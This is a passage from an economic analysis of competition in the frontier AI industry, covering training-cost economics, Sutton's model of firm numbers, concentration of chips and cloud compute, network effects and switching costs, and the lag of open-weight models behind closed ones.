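For this reason some competition scholars distrust market shares in digital industries. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, warn that today's share "may say little about next year". Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, wants authorities to infer market power only from shares that last and that exceed the usual threshold. He cites the rise of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. These examples are weaker than they look, because neither developer has reached the top three by business spending, and all suppliers outside the top three together have 5%. Google's fall from 21% to 9% is better evidence. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes tracking market power together with entry, innovation, switching, changes in firms'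 positions and access to essential inputs, with weights that vary over time.

A few firms already receive most business spending on AI, as in the mature oligopoly of Utterback's theory, but their shares are not stable. Anthropic's 55% share is therefore weak evidence about who will lead in 2030, but better evidence that the leader will have few rivals of comparable size. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, mainly because a handful of firms control the chips, cloud services and data that every developer needs.

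## Do training costs and computing power leave room for only a few developers?

A developer has to pay for the computing power, data and skilled researchers needed to train a model before it can sell any answers from it. Training costs the same however many customers the model serves, and each request then costs very little to answer. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from this cost structure that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly.

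### The natural-monopoly argument

Let F be the fixed cost of developing a model, c the cost of producing one more unit of output, and q the number of units sold. The average cost of a unit is then

F/q + c

Suppose that the development cost, F, is $10 billion and the cost of running the model, c, is $1 per million tokens. A firm that sells 10 billion million-token units has an average cost of $2 per unit, half of it for development. A rival with a tenth of that volume has to recover the same $10 billion from one billion units, so its average cost is $11. At any price between $2 and $11, the large firm makes a profit while its rival loses money.

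Under this formula, one firm always serves the market more cheaply than two, because two firms pay F twice. The saving matters less as the market grows. If two equal firms share sales of 20 billion units, each has an average cost of $2, compared with $1.50 for a single firm. If they share 200 billion units, each has an average cost of $1.10, compared with $1.05 for a single firm, and a five-cent difference is unlikely to decide which firms survive.

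Vipra and Korinek saw other advantages for the leaders. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so its developer spreads F over many uses. Engineers and chips were also scarce, so newcomers had to hire engineers away from the leading firms and compete with those firms for chips. These shortages were much milder below the frontier. Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted a handful of developers at the frontier and intense competition among developers of less capable models.

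When Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of their paper, OpenAI had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), reported that sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. The top model beat the second only about 55% of the time, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They took this to mean that the frontier was open to anyone prepared to spend enough.

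They still thought the market might become more concentrated, and the price war of 2024 is consistent with that. Prices barely covered running costs, which is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the running cost. At that price no firm recovers its fixed costs, and the firms with the least money eventually drop out. Fierce competition can therefore lead to a monopoly as well as prevent one. To tell which is happening, one needs some idea of how many firms can earn back their fixed costs.

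### How many developers a market can support

The economist John Sutton studied how the number of firms in an industry depends on its size and its fixed costs. In the simplest model of this kind, customers spend a fixed total, S, and N equal firms each decide how much to produce. Each firm takes in S/N. The more firms there are, the lower the price, and in this model each keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after running costs, or S/N² in all. New firms enter until that amount only just covers F, which gives

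N = √(S/F)

If total sales (S) are $180 billion a year and each firm's fixed costs (F) are $20 billion a year, the number of firms (N) is 3. Each firm takes in $60 billion and has a third of that, $20 billion, left to cover its fixed costs. If S quadruples to $720 billion, N only doubles, to 6, because each new firm takes customers and pushes down the price.

In some industries, technology largely dictates F, as when every producer needs a plant of a certain size. Sutton's main insight is that in others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and a larger market makes it worth spending more. If the three developers respond to the fourfold rise in S by raising F to $80 billion, N stays at 3 and the larger market still has no room for a fourth firm.

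Frontier AI is one of the industries where firms choose how much to spend, since a developer can nearly always make its model somewhat better by using more computing power. The figures above are illustrative, but the one for S is close to an actual estimate. Menlo Ventures put business spending on AI at $177 billion in 2026, though that includes applications and leaves out consumers. F is much harder to estimate. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. If F is $1 billion, the formula leaves room for 13 developers.

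The cost of one training run is too narrow a measure, however. Vipra and Korinek point out that most estimates cover only the final run and omit the trial runs before it. A developer whose model leads for a few months also has to start on the next one immediately. The relevant F is the whole yearly cost of staying at the frontier, including researchers and failed experiments. If a $180 billion market has room for three firms but not four, the implied F is between about $11 billion and $20 billion. That isn't absurd for an industry in which Anthropic alone took in nearly $17 billion in one quarter. But it is a guess derived from the number of firms, so it can't also be evidence for why there are so few.

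The growth rates are more informative. N stays constant only if F rises as fast as S, and by Menlo's estimate S rose more than fivefold in a year. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the largest models was doubling about every eight months in 2024, or growing 2.8-fold a year. If that rate still held in 2026, the number of developers the market had room for grew by more than a third. Business spending nevertheless became more concentrated. Perhaps total research budgets grew much faster than the cost of training runs, or perhaps new developers need more than a year to respond to a boom. Meta and SpaceX, both well-funded recent entrants, fit the second explanation.

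F cannot keep rising indefinitely. Vipra and Korinek cite a projection that, if models had kept growing at the rate of the time, the computing for a single model would have cost more than US GDP by 2036. If S keeps growing after developers reach their spending limit, Sutton's result implies more firms.

### Catching up with last year's frontier

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think that the size of the fixed cost, F, matters relative to demand, and that economists have paid too much attention to its absolute size. They compare the supposed $1 billion cost of training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025, and conclude that a fixed cost of this size does not keep anyone out of the market.

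The average-cost formula partly supports them. On their figures, OpenAI pays $6 billion in total. A rival with the same training cost and a tenth of the volume pays $1.5 billion, so its cost per unit is 2.5 times OpenAI's. That disadvantage is smaller than in the earlier example, where the ratio was 5.5, but still large enough to put the rival in trouble.

Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that the rival doesn't need to spend $1 billion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, from late 2024, cost just over $5 million. V3 was slightly behind OpenAI's best model but well ahead of GPT-4, the leader of 2023. With a training cost of $5 million and the same running costs per unit, the small rival in the last paragraph would produce its output about 16% more cheaply than OpenAI. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap training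 run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published training costs also exclude research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

They give two reasons to expect such imitation to continue. First, better training methods halve the cost of a given capability about every eight months, according to another Epoch AI estimate. They write that railroads would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved that quickly in the nineteenth century. Second, a model's performance improves slowly as computing power increases, so a developer can come fairly close to the best model for a small fraction of its cost.

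But the leaders can use better methods too, and they have kept spending more. According to the two Epoch AI estimates, the cost of matching an existing model was halving about every eight months, while the cost of the largest training runs was doubling just as fast. At those rates, if a frontier model costs $1 billion, a follower could match it two years later for $125 million, but a new frontier model would cost $8 billion. Some followers also cut costs by training on the leaders' outputs, but this requires a leader to copy.

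How much the leaders can charge depends on what customers need. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens, and its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 when it came out in August 2025. A monopolist would have had little reason to cut its price so far. Yet nearly all business spending on model APIs still goes to the frontier developers, so a model that was the best six months ago is evidently not good enough for a lot of work.

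Goldstein and Salib add that the leading products aren't identical. One customer may find Claude better at writing code, another may prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both. The simple version of Sutton's model assumes identical products, so it may understate how many firms can survive.

This is a persuasive case against monopoly, but it doesn't show that there will be many developers at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib imagine a fiercely competitive AI market in 2045 where four leading companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1% of it as profit. They also suggest that today's number of frontier firms, which they put at roughly four, may be close to ideal for innovation, because a developer with no prospect of profit has no reason to attempt the next model. Vipra and Korinek likewise expected a few leaders with many competitors behind them. The main disagreement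 is about whether the followers are close enough to hold down the leaders' prices.

### Who owns the computing power

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis, and concede that those markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* traces the chip supply chain in 2023. Only Nvidia designed the H100, the chip then used for the most advanced models. Only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) could make it, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. A new chip factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to set up.

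Ownership of the finished chips is a little more widely spread. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (companies that run vast data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

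| Layer | Leading firms | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | ASML alone | 2023 | Slawson |
| Manufacture of the H100 | TSMC alone | 2023 | Slawson |
| General cloud services | Amazon 32%, Microsoft 23%, Google 10% | 2023 | Slawson |
| Ownership of AI compute | Five hyperscalers, 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Nvidia's position has weakened since 2023, mainly because of Google. About three-quarters of Google's compute runs on TPUs, which Google designs and Broadcom helps supply. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (Josh You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Because Google already owns more compute than anyone else, its competition with Nvidia could make the chip market less concentrated while the market for compute becomes more so.

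Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic rely almost entirely on the five hyperscalers. Renting helps newcomers because it turns much of the fixed cost of a data centre, which would otherwise be beyond a start-up's means, into a running cost. By July 2026 the big technology companies had spent over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and expected to add $745 billion during the year, according to Morales (2026) in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments alone at $811 billion.

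Compute is also still available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's supply, although their share may become much larger within a few years. If it does, a newcomer would have to outbid them for chips or wait for new ones.

Suppliers of compute may do well however many developers survive. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Chip and compute providers win in all four. In the scenario named after Brent crude oil, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil but only very large companies can afford to produce them, and most of the value goes to the owners of infrastructure. Frontier developers earn enough to justify their valuations only in the scenario where capital requirements stay high and models stay different.

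### What the cloud companies' stakes give them

Google is the AI company most like Adolph Zukor's Paramount, which owned its own cinemas. Google owns its chip designs, its data centres, a frontier developer, and the search engine and phone software that bring models to the public. Most of the other links between layers of the industry are investments and contracts. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by November 2024, and its investment gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services. That arrangement is more like the contracts that tied radio stations to NBC and CBS than like Paramount's ownership of cinemas.

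Goldstein and Salib observe that no cloud company owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright or controls it, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, but in February 2026 it also joined Nvidia and SoftBank in a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI. Direct competitors do business together too. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business. A company loses money if it ruins a developer it has invested in or a rival that rents its computers.

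Slawson fears that a dominant supplier might accept such a loss. It could stop renting compute to competing developers, wait for them to fail and then raise the price of its own models. Google has the most mixed incentives because it competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it cloud services. A refusal would also be hard to identify during a shortage, when a supplier can say it needs the chips for its own models.

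Suppliers sometimes have the opposite incentive. Nvidia gains from having more customers who depend on it. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Vipra and Korinek describe how Nvidia gave a new cloud company, CoreWeave, preferential access to its chips to make the cloud market more competitive.

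In a longer comparison, Princeton CITP finds today's arrangements more dangerous than those of the railroads, electric utilities or telephone carriers. Regulators eventually limited what those companies could charge, but a cloud company that sells access to models faces no such limit. The older companies also could not easily see which of their customers were prospering, and a railroad that did know would not have known how to run a farm. A cloud company can see which applications send the most requests, and it may already sell a similar one.

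These are good reasons for applications companies to worry, but they have less bearing on the number of frontier developers. Although the essay treats OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of Microsoft and Amazon, a developer with Anthropic's revenue and several suppliers can bargain. A few firms control an input that every developer needs and nobody could quickly replace, but so far they have mostly competed to sell it. That could change quickly if the leading developers take up most of the world's compute, or if one hyperscaler pulls far ahead of the rest.

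### If the boom ends

The railroad-style bust that Wheeler warned of in November 2026 could consolidate the industry without any supplier refusing a customer, unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP recounts how American railroads consolidated in the decades following a financial panic in 1873, until just seven groups of financiers had control of two-thirds of the track at the start of the twentieth century. J.P. Morgan's syndicate, for instance, put together the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s had similar results. Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors, and Verizon absorbed MCI, formerly WorldCom. Sutton's formula also implies that a bust would leave room for fewer developers. If S in the earlier example fell by half and F stayed at $20 billion, there would be room for two developers instead of three.

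Those busts left useful infrastructure behind. Railroad track laid in the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and businesses in the following decades relied on fibre-optic cable from the 1990s. AI chips last only one to three years, by Princeton CITP's estimate, so a newcomer that bought a failed company's data centre cheaply could not use it to compete for long. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash from their other businesses to keep replacing their chips.

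Short-lived chips have some advantage for newcomers. The survivors' chips would lose their value just as quickly, so a well-funded company that entered during the recovery would be buying new ones at the same time as everybody else. Buildings and power connections last much longer and would favour their existing owners.

The hyperscalers also have less spare cash than they did. Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion in October 2026, according to Parekh. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Big Tech's own revenues had paid for most AI infrastructure for years, but that the industry now relied increasingly on complex and opaque financing. Still, Amazon could improve its cash position by building less, and its cloud business made an operating profit of about $18 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI loses money and has no comparable business to support it. In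 a bust, the independent developers would probably run short of cash first, and the obvious buyers would be the cloud companies that already supply them and own part of them.

This reasoning applies mainly to the United States. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could withstand a crash better, and perhaps profit from it, because its AI sector draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and because universities, smaller companies and hedge funds do some of the work. A crash might therefore leave fewer frontier developers in the United States but a more divided market worldwide, as Chinese developers gained ground in other countries.

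## Does AI have network effects like the telephone's?

High training costs limit how many developers can survive, but they give customers no reason to prefer the largest one. A network effect gives them that reason, and in most American towns it did more than costs to end telephone competition. If AI had a similar effect, the leading developer could keep its customers even after a rival released a better model. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that AI doesn't work this way, although several weaker forces favor larger developers or make it harder for customers to switch.

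### How a network effect tips a market

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, offer a service at the same price. Let d be A's quality advantage, which is negative if B is better. Let nA and nB be their shares of users, and let b be the value of sharing a network with everybody else. A new user picks A if

d + b(nA − nB) > 0

Suppose a service like the telephone has b = 10, and B is the better product, so d = −2. If A has 70% of users and B has 30%, the sum is −2 + (10 × 0.4) = 2, and the new user picks the worse product. The next user does the same, and A's share climbs towards 100%. The two terms cancel out when A has 60% of users, so B can take the market only if A starts below that share.

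Now let b = 0.5. Even if A had every user, its network would add only 0.5, which is less than B's quality advantage of 2. New users therefore all pick B, despite A's early lead.

B still takes the whole market in that example because everyone agrees it is better. When tastes differ, both suppliers can survive if b is small. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, but users' values of d are spread evenly from −4 to 4. If people choose again each year after seeing last year's shares, the distance between A's share and 50% is multiplied by b/4 each year. With b = 8, a share of 60% grows to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. With b = 1, it falls to 52.5% and then to about 50.6%.

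Interconnection removes the effect, because a customer of either supplier can reach everybody and the choice depends only on d. Multi-homing weakens it more gradually. Anyone who has both services can be reached on either network, so only people with a single service count towards nA − nB. If 60% of a town has only A's telephone and 30% has only B's, the difference is 0.3. If 20% has only A's, 10% has only B's and the rest have both, the difference is 0.1.

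Without interconnection, a telephone on an independent network could not reach Bell's subscribers, but a chatbot can explain a tax form no matter which chatbot the neighbours use. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) gives as its first reason to doubt that AI will follow search and social media that most AI tools serve one person at a time. For a chatbot, b is therefore close to zero, though it may be slightly higher because colleagues swap tips and a popular model attracts more add-ons.

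### Learning from user data

A search engine can have something like a network effect even though its users never contact one another. Each click helps show which result was useful, so more searches produce better results, which attract more searches. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* attributes Google's victory over Microsoft in search to this loop.

Asoni and colleagues think the loop is much weaker in AI. It is harder to learn automatically from a conversation than from a click, and training on text that earlier models wrote can compound their errors. Silicon Continent points out that in business use, the data that would improve a model sits on the customer's servers, and contracts usually bar the developer from training on it. The gap in scale is also smaller. By 2008 Google had far more search data than Microsoft, but the leading AI developers are not so far ahead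 of the makers of open-weight models.

Consumers' conversations are easier for developers to use, but OpenAI's far larger consumer audience evidently did not give it a model that businesses preferred. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) describes a study of worldwide mobile app use from May 2023 to December 2025, in which ChatGPT had about 79% of the market, Google's Gemini about 12% and Anthropic's Claude under 1%. Yet by Menlo Ventures' estimate, businesses spent more on Anthropic's models in 2026 than on all other developers' models combined.

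Silicon Continent concedes that coding may be an exception. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which is a clearer signal than a polite reply from a user. A feedback loop among the programmers who use Claude could therefore explain part of Anthropic's lead. The revenue figures are not enough to distinguish this effect from Anthropic simply having trained a better model.

An essay on the website of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that the more a company knows about its users, the better it can serve them and the more users it attracts, which it calls a "perfect lock-in effect". The essay offers no figures and doesn't distinguish between two effects of data. Data may improve the model for everybody, which gives larger companies an advantage, or improve the service for one person, which makes that person reluctant to leave.

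### Memory and the cost of leaving

According to Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory of past chats in April 2025 and told users they would not have to repeat themselves as often. By September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all had some form of memory. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, found that Claude's was on by default even for free users.

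An assistant's memory of a user makes it more useful to that user but not to anyone else, so it creates a switching cost without a network effect. Existing customers will move to a rival only if its advantage exceeds the trouble of moving. This slows shifts in market share but doesn't push the market toward a single supplier, because it helps small suppliers as well as the leader keep their customers and gives new customers no reason to choose the leader.

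Rivals have also made it easier to switch assistants. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for bringing memories into Gemini. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant to get a summary of what it has stored, then pastes that summary into Gemini. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations, that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and that Claude accepts a memory summary. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple for people who know where to look.

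Tech and Social Cohesion warns that chatbots may be locking users in as social media did, only faster. The comparison is only partly right, because people who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, whereas chatbot users can move an assistant's memory to another service in a file, if imperfectly. Gaertner notes that such a file records the old system's interpretation of what the user meant, so the assistant's misunderstandings may carry over.

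### How often consumers switch

Payment records give a better idea of the size of these costs. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card transactions by 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. Only 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service in that month. Of all consumers, 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, so about five in six paying consumers had an OpenAI product.

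Customer loyalty does not explain OpenAI's lead. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other kinds of subscription. Some who stopped probably went back to a free version rather than joining a competitor. But switching between providers rose around major model releases, which suggests that quality often outweighed the trouble of moving.

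A second data set shows higher retention. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who did not also pay for Claude were still subscribers, against 72.5% of those who did. If the first group kept leaving at the same rate, about 65% would remain after a year, well above the range that Egan and colleagues found. YipitData uses emailed receipts and may miss some cancellations, which would overstate retention. The difference between the two groups is probably more reliable than either percentage, and it fits the idea that people leave more readily when they already have an alternative.

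Egan and colleagues also found that fewer consumers now pay for several services. They link the decline to the services' growing abilities, since people who once needed two assistants for different jobs can now do both with one. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily show that memory has locked consumers in.

Habit has some influence on how people rate AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly through technology forums, in late 2025. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. Part of that gap may be because people who have already left one assistant are harder to please.

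### Businesses that build round one model

A business that switches AI models has more to move than a consumer does. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economics consultancy Fideres, lists what businesses build up around a model: workflows, custom skills, connections to other software, specially trained agents, and staff who know how to use them all. Fideres thinks these do much more to keep customers than a technical lead does. Developers who switch models also have to retest their applications. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that this retesting may make switching costs larger than they look, though it adds that customers may stay because they prefer the model they have.

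One way to judge the danger is to count how many businesses use more than one supplier. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 business leaders and other professionals in May 2025, and 80.4% of those whose organisations used AI reported using several models. Demirer and colleagues examined usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that this was much less common.

| Who was counted | Date | Share using more than one |
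|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use AI (Asoni and colleagues) | May 2025 | 80.4% used several models |
| Firms with API use on Azure (Demirer and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | About 50% used several models in a month |
| Chatbot users from technology forums (Awan and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 82.4% had used two or more chatbots in six months |
| Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | October 2026 | At least half paid both OpenAI and Anthropic |

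The survey probably exaggerates multi-homing. Asoni and colleagues wrote to the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital research, and 0.5% of recipients gave usable answers, so the sample likely contains many enthusiasts. An organisation also counts as multi-homing if its lawyers use Microsoft Copilot and its programmers use Claude, even if neither group could easily switch. The paper discloses that Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and that the other three authors had advised technology companies, including Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. Those companies benefit if regulators believe the market is competitive.

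The Azure records show firms' actual use rather than what they reported. The share using several models doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. But Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models, so a firm that bought Claude elsewhere would appear to use only OpenAI's, while a firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using several.

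A firm that sends 95% of its work to one model is still in a better position than a household with only a Bell telephone. It has tested an alternative, so its main supplier risks losing business by raising prices. Services such as OpenRouter make the firm's threat to leave more credible, because a programmer can change models there without rewriting the connection, or name a backup in case the first choice fails.

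Software can even choose a model for each request. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "routers" that would send a legal question to a legal model and simple arithmetic to a cheap one. Many of its authors work at Martian, which develops routers, but they concede that most people stay with one model because it is easier.

### Default placement

Many people use whatever product comes with their phone or search engine. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta's *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* describes how this hurt Netscape, which made an early web browser. Netscape lost its cheapest ways of reaching customers, Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, and Netscape's business of selling browsers collapsed.

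Google has the best placement in AI, since it can offer Gemini through its phones, search engine and email. That was worth about 12% of mobile app use by the end of 2025, with very little direct revenue. Gemini's real reach is probably larger, because app data leave out people who meet it in a search page. Even so, defaults had not overcome ChatGPT's head start. (An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying for default placement.)

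People have also sought out an assistant without such placement. In late February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, many users moved to Claude in a protest called QuitGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI's number of active users hardly changed, because the publicity brought new people to AI assistants generally. The researchers quoted by the Robert H. Smith School of Business had seen the same pattern after every major model release they tracked. They warn that growth will slow, and that a supplier may then have to take users from its competitors to gain any.

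Defaults may be more powerful when the product is free. Asoni and colleagues argue that AI differs from search because providers charge for it, which lets a newcomer compete on price. This is true for businesses, but *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that most chatbot users have a free version and never see the price differences. A newcomer cannot undercut a free service, and it has to pay for the computing behind every free answer, while another copy of Internet Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing. Google can cover that cost for longer than a start-up can, so free defaults favour companies with other sources of income.

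### Agents and shared protocols

AI agents could create a network effect much more like the telephone's. Suppose a diner's agent books a table by negotiating with the restaurant's agent. If A's agents could deal only with each other, diners would want the supplier that most restaurants used, and restaurants would want the one that most diners used. The value of b would be large again, and the monopoly in personal agents that Colville fears would become much more likely.

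Menlo Ventures' figure for agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens does not measure this effect, because it counts requests to models, not dealings between agents. The effect's direction is also uncertain. The Wharton economist Pinar Yildirim, interviewed in PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive*, thinks AI strengthens some network effects but replaces others, which weakens the link between a platform's size and its market power.

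Shared protocols are the nearest thing AI has to interconnection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is an open standard for connecting an assistant to files and applications. Connecting five assistants to twenty applications takes twenty-five implementations of the protocol, one for each assistant and application, instead of a hundred separate connectors, one for each pair. A company that changes assistants can keep its connectors, so MCP reduces one of the switching costs on Fideres' list.

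However, MCP does not connect one supplier's customers to another's. Google's 2025 Agent2Agent protocol comes closer, because it lets agents from different suppliers exchange messages and divide up tasks. If most suppliers support it, a diner's agent can reach any restaurant's agent and b stays small.

Both protocols belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Google handed over Agent2Agent in June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. No single developer can now close either protocol, but nobody can force a developer to keep supporting one. A telephone regulator, by contrast, could order a company to connect calls. Suppliers also decide which customers can use connections, and Vonk found that free and paid plans differed most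 in access to them.

### RAND's model of several ecosystems

In an April 2026 working paper, *Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion*, the research organisation RAND tried to model how all these forces work together and predicted that several groups of AI products will each keep part of the market. This account relies on *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As that ChatGPT-5.5 wrote, so the details deserve some caution.

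RAND starts from the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads. If x is the share of potential customers who already have the product, the share who adopt it in the next period is

(p + rx)(1 − x)

Here p represents adoption on people's own initiative and r represents imitation of others. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.4, another 5.4% of potential customers adopt when a tenth already have the product, 11% when half do, and 3.8% when nine-tenths do. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

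RAND also accounts for competing suppliers, customers who switch, and "relative net value", which is a product's worth to a customer minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. That worth depends on reliability, legal compliance and fit with existing software as well as capability. A bank may pay for a frontier model while a small shop uses a cheap Chinese one, so both suppliers can grow. Early entrants benefit from habit and switching costs, but only while their products remain good enough. RAND also warns governments that subsidising AI adoption in general may mostly help the strongest foreign suppliers.

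RAND's forecast rests largely on the assumption that customers want different things. In the tipping model, this means a wide range of d, which lets two suppliers survive even with a modest network effect. But Egan and colleagues found that consumers have weak preferences for particular providers and increasingly treat the services as substitutes. If the range of d narrows, a smaller b can tip the market. A b of 1 did not tip the market when d ran from −4 to 4, but it would if d ran only from −0.5 to 0.5. The forecast is therefore more plausible for banks and hospitals than for people choosing a general assistant at $30 a month or less.

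## Can open-weight models keep the market open?

Open-weight models give customers more independence than the ability to switch suppliers does, because anyone with suitable computers can run one without an account with its developer. In 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude. If Windsurf had built its product on downloaded weights, no developer could have taken them away. Its rival Cursor has since built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026).

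### What a release gives away

People who download a model's weights can run it and train it further for their own purposes. They usually don't get the training data, so they cannot repeat the original training or check what went into it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks AI developers to describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. Some licences also limit what users may do. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted.

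Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, as the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) acknowledges. But it has no duty to release the weights of its next model, and an old model soon loses most of its commercial value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026 and found that a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Weights do not wear out, so the cause was the arrival of better models. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, but a permanent right to use last year's model is clearly worth much less than a continuing supply of new ones.

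### How far behind are they?

The usual measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's September report gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap is wider in computer security, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the best open model with earlier closed ones.

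The latest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Its lag grew by 29 days because the best open model falls another day behind every day until a better open one replaces it.

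It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open developers took to match the first leading model of each. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which began the second era, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which began the third. The time roughly halved with each era. Raschka's figures show no such trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

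The two results are compatible because the leaders have also sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 213 days in the first. An open developer now takes less time to match a given model, but by then the leaders have usually released another.

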